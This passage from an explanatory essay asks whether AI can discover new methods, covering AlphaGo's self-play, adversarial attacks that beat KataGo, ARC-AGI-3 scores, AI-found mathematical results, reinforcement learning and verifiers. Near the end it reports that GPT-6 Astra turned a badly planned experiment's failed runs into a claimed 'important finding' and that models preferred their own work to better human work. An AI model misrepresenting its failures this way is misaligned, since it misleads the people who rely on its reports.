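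The studies here also did not test models on reforms of a whole society, so little evidence supports a confident answer about one. Participants in a survey experiment respond separately, usually within minutes, whereas a new tax or rent cap changes prices, other people's behaviour and everyone's expectations, which is the problem Lucas described. CivWorldBench does include long chains of reactions, and models predicted effects poorly there, but its civilisations are not real people.

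Predicted effects are more useful for deciding what to try. A government agency with 50 possible reminder letters could use a language model to pick the five most promising, then test those on real people. With a correlation of 0.85, this would probably work well even if every predicted effect were three times too large.

Li and colleagues found some support for this approach in their game. They had four models advise an AI player on its plans, then played each plan out several times for 20 turns. When they added the advised plans to the player's own and chose whichever did best in trial runs, the final score rose by an average of 2.4 points in further runs. Choosing plans by the models' forecasts alone did not clearly raise the score.

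When a trial is impossible, a user can still run the placebo test by asking for the same forecast several times each with no change, with the proposed policy, and with a trivial version of it, such as a tax of one cent instead of one dollar. If the one-cent tax moves the forecast as far as the one-dollar tax, the predicted effect is not evidence about the tax.

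## Whether AI can find methods that were not in its training data

The invented farm's system could not propose crop rotation because its option set contained only doses of fertiliser. A program that plays the board game Go has every legal move in its option set, so it could in principle use strategies that no person has tried, but whether it does depends on how it learns.

### From imitation to self-play in Go

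In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. One of its neural networks had learned to imitate people from about 30 million positions in their games. Training lowered the quantity

−log p(a|s)

where p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to a, the move the human played in position s. If the human missed a brilliant move, the network gets no more credit for finding it than for a blunder.

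AlphaGo went beyond imitation by playing against versions of itself to learn which positions tend to win, and by searching ahead during matches. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that turned out to be excellent, though its network trained to imitate humans estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself and trained its network to lower

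(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, p(a) is the probability it gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of its search that the program spent on that move. The last part still trains the network to imitate, but now it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead. The improved network then guides a better search. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse.

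Through self-play, a system produces moves that nobody has recorded, and it uses the score to decide which ones to keep. In Go, the score is easy to compute and always correct, because the rules determine a winner even when both players are beginners.

A program can play millions of games against itself and still miss a simple strategy. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time.

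| KataGo version | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before defensive training | Original | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before defensive training | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023, after defensive training | Original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023, after defensive training | Original | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| 2024, after more defensive training | New | 65,536 | 56% |

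The defence added positions from the attacks to KataGo's training. It almost stopped the original attacker, but the researchers then retrained the attacker and beat the updated program with a ring in a different part of the board. KataGo's developer added positions from newer attacks in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the source of the last row, reports that another attack, using a larger, oblong ring, still won more than half its games. Defensive training has made attacks harder to find but has not removed the weakness.

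KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had probably met few of the rings of stones that the attack uses. Adding the missing examples fixed the problem of displaced coins in CoinRun, but it may not be enough in Go, where an attacker can search for another weakness after each repair. The attack is also a new method that a machine found by exploring with a clear score, and it beat a program that had learned by exploring with the same score.

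### Games with unknown rules

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, but in *ARC-AGI-3*, a test released in March 2026, a system enters unfamiliar games without instructions. It has to act, see what changes, and work out the rules and the goal before it can plan. The score depends on how efficiently it does this. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

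By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. These figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the test, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% in September, also on an adapted set-up. According to the software company MindStudio, the adaptation matters because it can preserve the model's reasoning between steps. Testing a model this way is reasonable if people also use it this way, but it makes comparisons with older models misleading, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to keep working out the rules again.

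These scores suggest that language models can cope with unfamiliar rules. They are weaker evidence that models can invent methods, because a designer gave every game a solution that ordinary people can find. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that earlier tests in the series became easier to overfit as developers built training data aimed at them, which may also explain some of this year's rise in scores. Open problems in mathematics avoid both difficulties, because nobody has a solution to put in the training data.

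### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points are marked on a flat surface. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the answer that he and most experts expected.

In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. A finer grid does better. If we shrink it so that a distance of √65 spacings becomes one unit, each such point has 16 others at distance 1, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Larger grids allow numbers with even more such sums. In this way Erdős obtained about

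n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this must happen for any arrangement of points. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked and simplified the proof. We can write the points of a square grid as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i² = −1. The proof replaces these with richer number systems, in which each number has 2f whole-number coordinates instead of two. The numbers form a grid in 2f dimensions. Taking a bounded piece of that grid and projecting it onto a plane gives

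at most A^f points and at least ½B^f unit distances

If B is larger than A and both stay fixed as f grows, the number of pairs grows roughly as the number of points to the power log B / log A, which is greater than 1. The remaining task is to find number systems that keep B above A as f grows, and a 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich helps find them.

The improvement is tiny. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The conjecture is still false, because it was about every possible n.

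### How new the proof was

Nearly every part of the argument has a precedent. Alon and colleagues trace one step to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and note that others had used the same infinite families of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. They describe letting f grow without limit as new.

Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains why people would have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing f, but he found such constructions hard to think through, and they often fail.

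According to Thomas Bloom, to find the counterexample a person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persistence with other number systems, and enough number theory to recognise that existing theorems would complete the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts on the paper would have found a counterexample if somebody had gathered them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. According to Scientific American, trial and error has different drawbacks and benefits for a language model than for a person.

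Arul Shankar gives the model more credit. He read its reasoning, most of which was an attempt to build a counterexample, and concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The disagreement is mainly about emphasis. The model combined old tools in a new way. A good deal of admired human mathematics does the same, so a definition of "new method" that excludes the model's work would exclude that mathematics too.

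Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need. If k is the number of bits in the shortest sufficient set of hints, and t is the time the expert then needs, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sets. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is one bit, though a surprising one. Further hints would be to generalise the usual construction and to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that the list for a famous 2010 proof about a related problem, by Guth and Katz, would be much longer.

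He had at first misunderstood the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also bet that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions could not be explained this way.

### Proofs as well as counterexamples

*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses several results that OpenAI released in the autumn. One concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known since 2018 that at least five are needed. The 2018 proof used a set of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four colours, and others later found such a set with only 509 points.

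OpenAI's proof that at least six colours are needed first shows that if five were enough, they would also be enough for a more regular kind of colouring, called weak measurable. It then shows that no such colouring with five colours exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings for decades, but according to Gasarch, using them to draw a conclusion about all colourings was new. When he heard about the result, he assumed OpenAI had searched for a larger set of points.

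Gasarch was more impressed by a proof of the Erdős–Turán conjecture. The conjecture says that any set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. Bloom and Sisask had proved it for sequences of three numbers in 2020, and Gasarch expected people to get no further than four. OpenAI's model proved it for every length, apparently with deep mathematics, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed the proof.

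Later in October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with three parts, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables, trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods need fewer, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes about

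2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant, multiplied by a much smaller factor. The number in front of n now shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c can work. It shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.13 when n has about 3,000 digits.

Since 1999, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, and that the algorithm gives no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

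His account covers what the algorithm does, not where its ideas came from, so the case is weaker evidence about novelty than the unit distance proof. Anthropic published its own refutation and dates its model's central algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and an elementary one followed a month later, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The answer was evidently within reach of human mathematics, though people who can simplify a proof would not necessarily have found it.

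### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A language model first learns to predict text, which is a form of imitation. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This resembles AlphaGo's self-play, so one might expect it to produce new methods too.

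Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented test with two problems shows why k matters.

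| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better when it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. With many attempts, the base models solved problems that the trained models could not, and the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already had.

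*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the finding for standard training and explains it. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that would require a new method. The paper argues that training on a curriculum that builds up to hard problems in stages can enable a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve in the same number of attempts. In Go, self-play provides a curriculum automatically because the opponent is always about as good as the player, so even a beginner wins some games.

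Long arguments also blur the distinction between adding a method and making an existing one more likely. If a proof has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. The base model could already produce every step, but nobody could in practice have obtained the whole proof from it. Large values of k can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that guesses a short numerical answer hundreds of times may get it right by luck.

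The 2025 result can be right about the models it tested without limiting what later models can discover. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a checkable score is enough by itself for a model to find new methods.

### Models that know only old texts

The clearest way to tell discovery from recall would be to train a model only on texts from before a discovery and test whether it can make the discovery itself. Researchers have begun to build such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one, and another, called talkie, is trained on texts up to 1930.

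One could give the 1913 model the physics of its day and ask for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. He completed his own theory of gravity, general relativity, in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of invention if no later text had leaked into the training data, but failure would be hard to interpret because it might reflect the model's size or how little text it was trained on. Talkie, for example, has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and far less text survives from before 1930 than today's leading models train on.

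Some indirect evidence comes from *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), which used models to measure how surprising newer scientific papers were. For a text of N words, or pieces of words, perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely words. Papers with a transformative impact tended to be among the surprising ones. If a model trained on earlier work gives an important paper a low probability, it will rarely write something like it unprompted. But a low probability is not zero, and AlphaGo's one-in-10,000 move was also improbable for an imitator. (The measure only covers wording, so it can miss a breakthrough in technique that its authors describe in ordinary language.)

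### What a verifier adds

Improbable ideas are useful only if someone can pick out the good ones. This is possible with a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks, with little effort, whether a proposed solution is right. If one of 10,000 attempted proofs is correct, a perfect checker will accept only that one, but a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs will also accept about 100 bad ones.

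Many people therefore attribute the successes in Go and mathematics to the verifier. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, observes that AI's best independent work has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood adds that people hear about the solved problems but not about all the false proofs, and that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

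If the explanation is right, AI should do worse where answers are hard to check. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra planned one pilot experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

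The November results were similar. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

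Relying on a first attempt is the opposite of what worked in Go, and a model that rates its own poor draft above a better one can't be its own verifier. But Epoch's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a verifier, because coding tasks are easy to check and also have clearer instructions and far more examples in the training data. A better test would be to give a model the same open-ended task with and without a reliable way to check its work.

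The mathematical results also fit the explanation less well than they seem to. Alon and colleagues note that the model produced the unit distance proof in a single attempt, and that people checked it afterwards. The model may have been trained on checkable problems, but it found this proof without a proof checker to guide it or anything like a score that rose as it got closer. Sawin says the early calculations gave no sign that the approach would work.

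Another limit is that a verifier can only check what a system tries. This is why KataGo lost to the ring attack even though it had a perfect verifier for every game it played. Similarly, people had been able to check any proposed counterexample to Erdős's conjecture for 80 years, but few looked for one.

Imperfect verifiers can still be useful if somebody keeps comparing them with the real goal, as the AI agents in the virtual cell contest did with their substitute test. For a proposed tax, there may be no real result to compare with until a government introduces it. An AI system can list thousands of tax designs, but the only quick way to check them is usually to forecast their effects, which the language models in the Freeciv experiments did badly.
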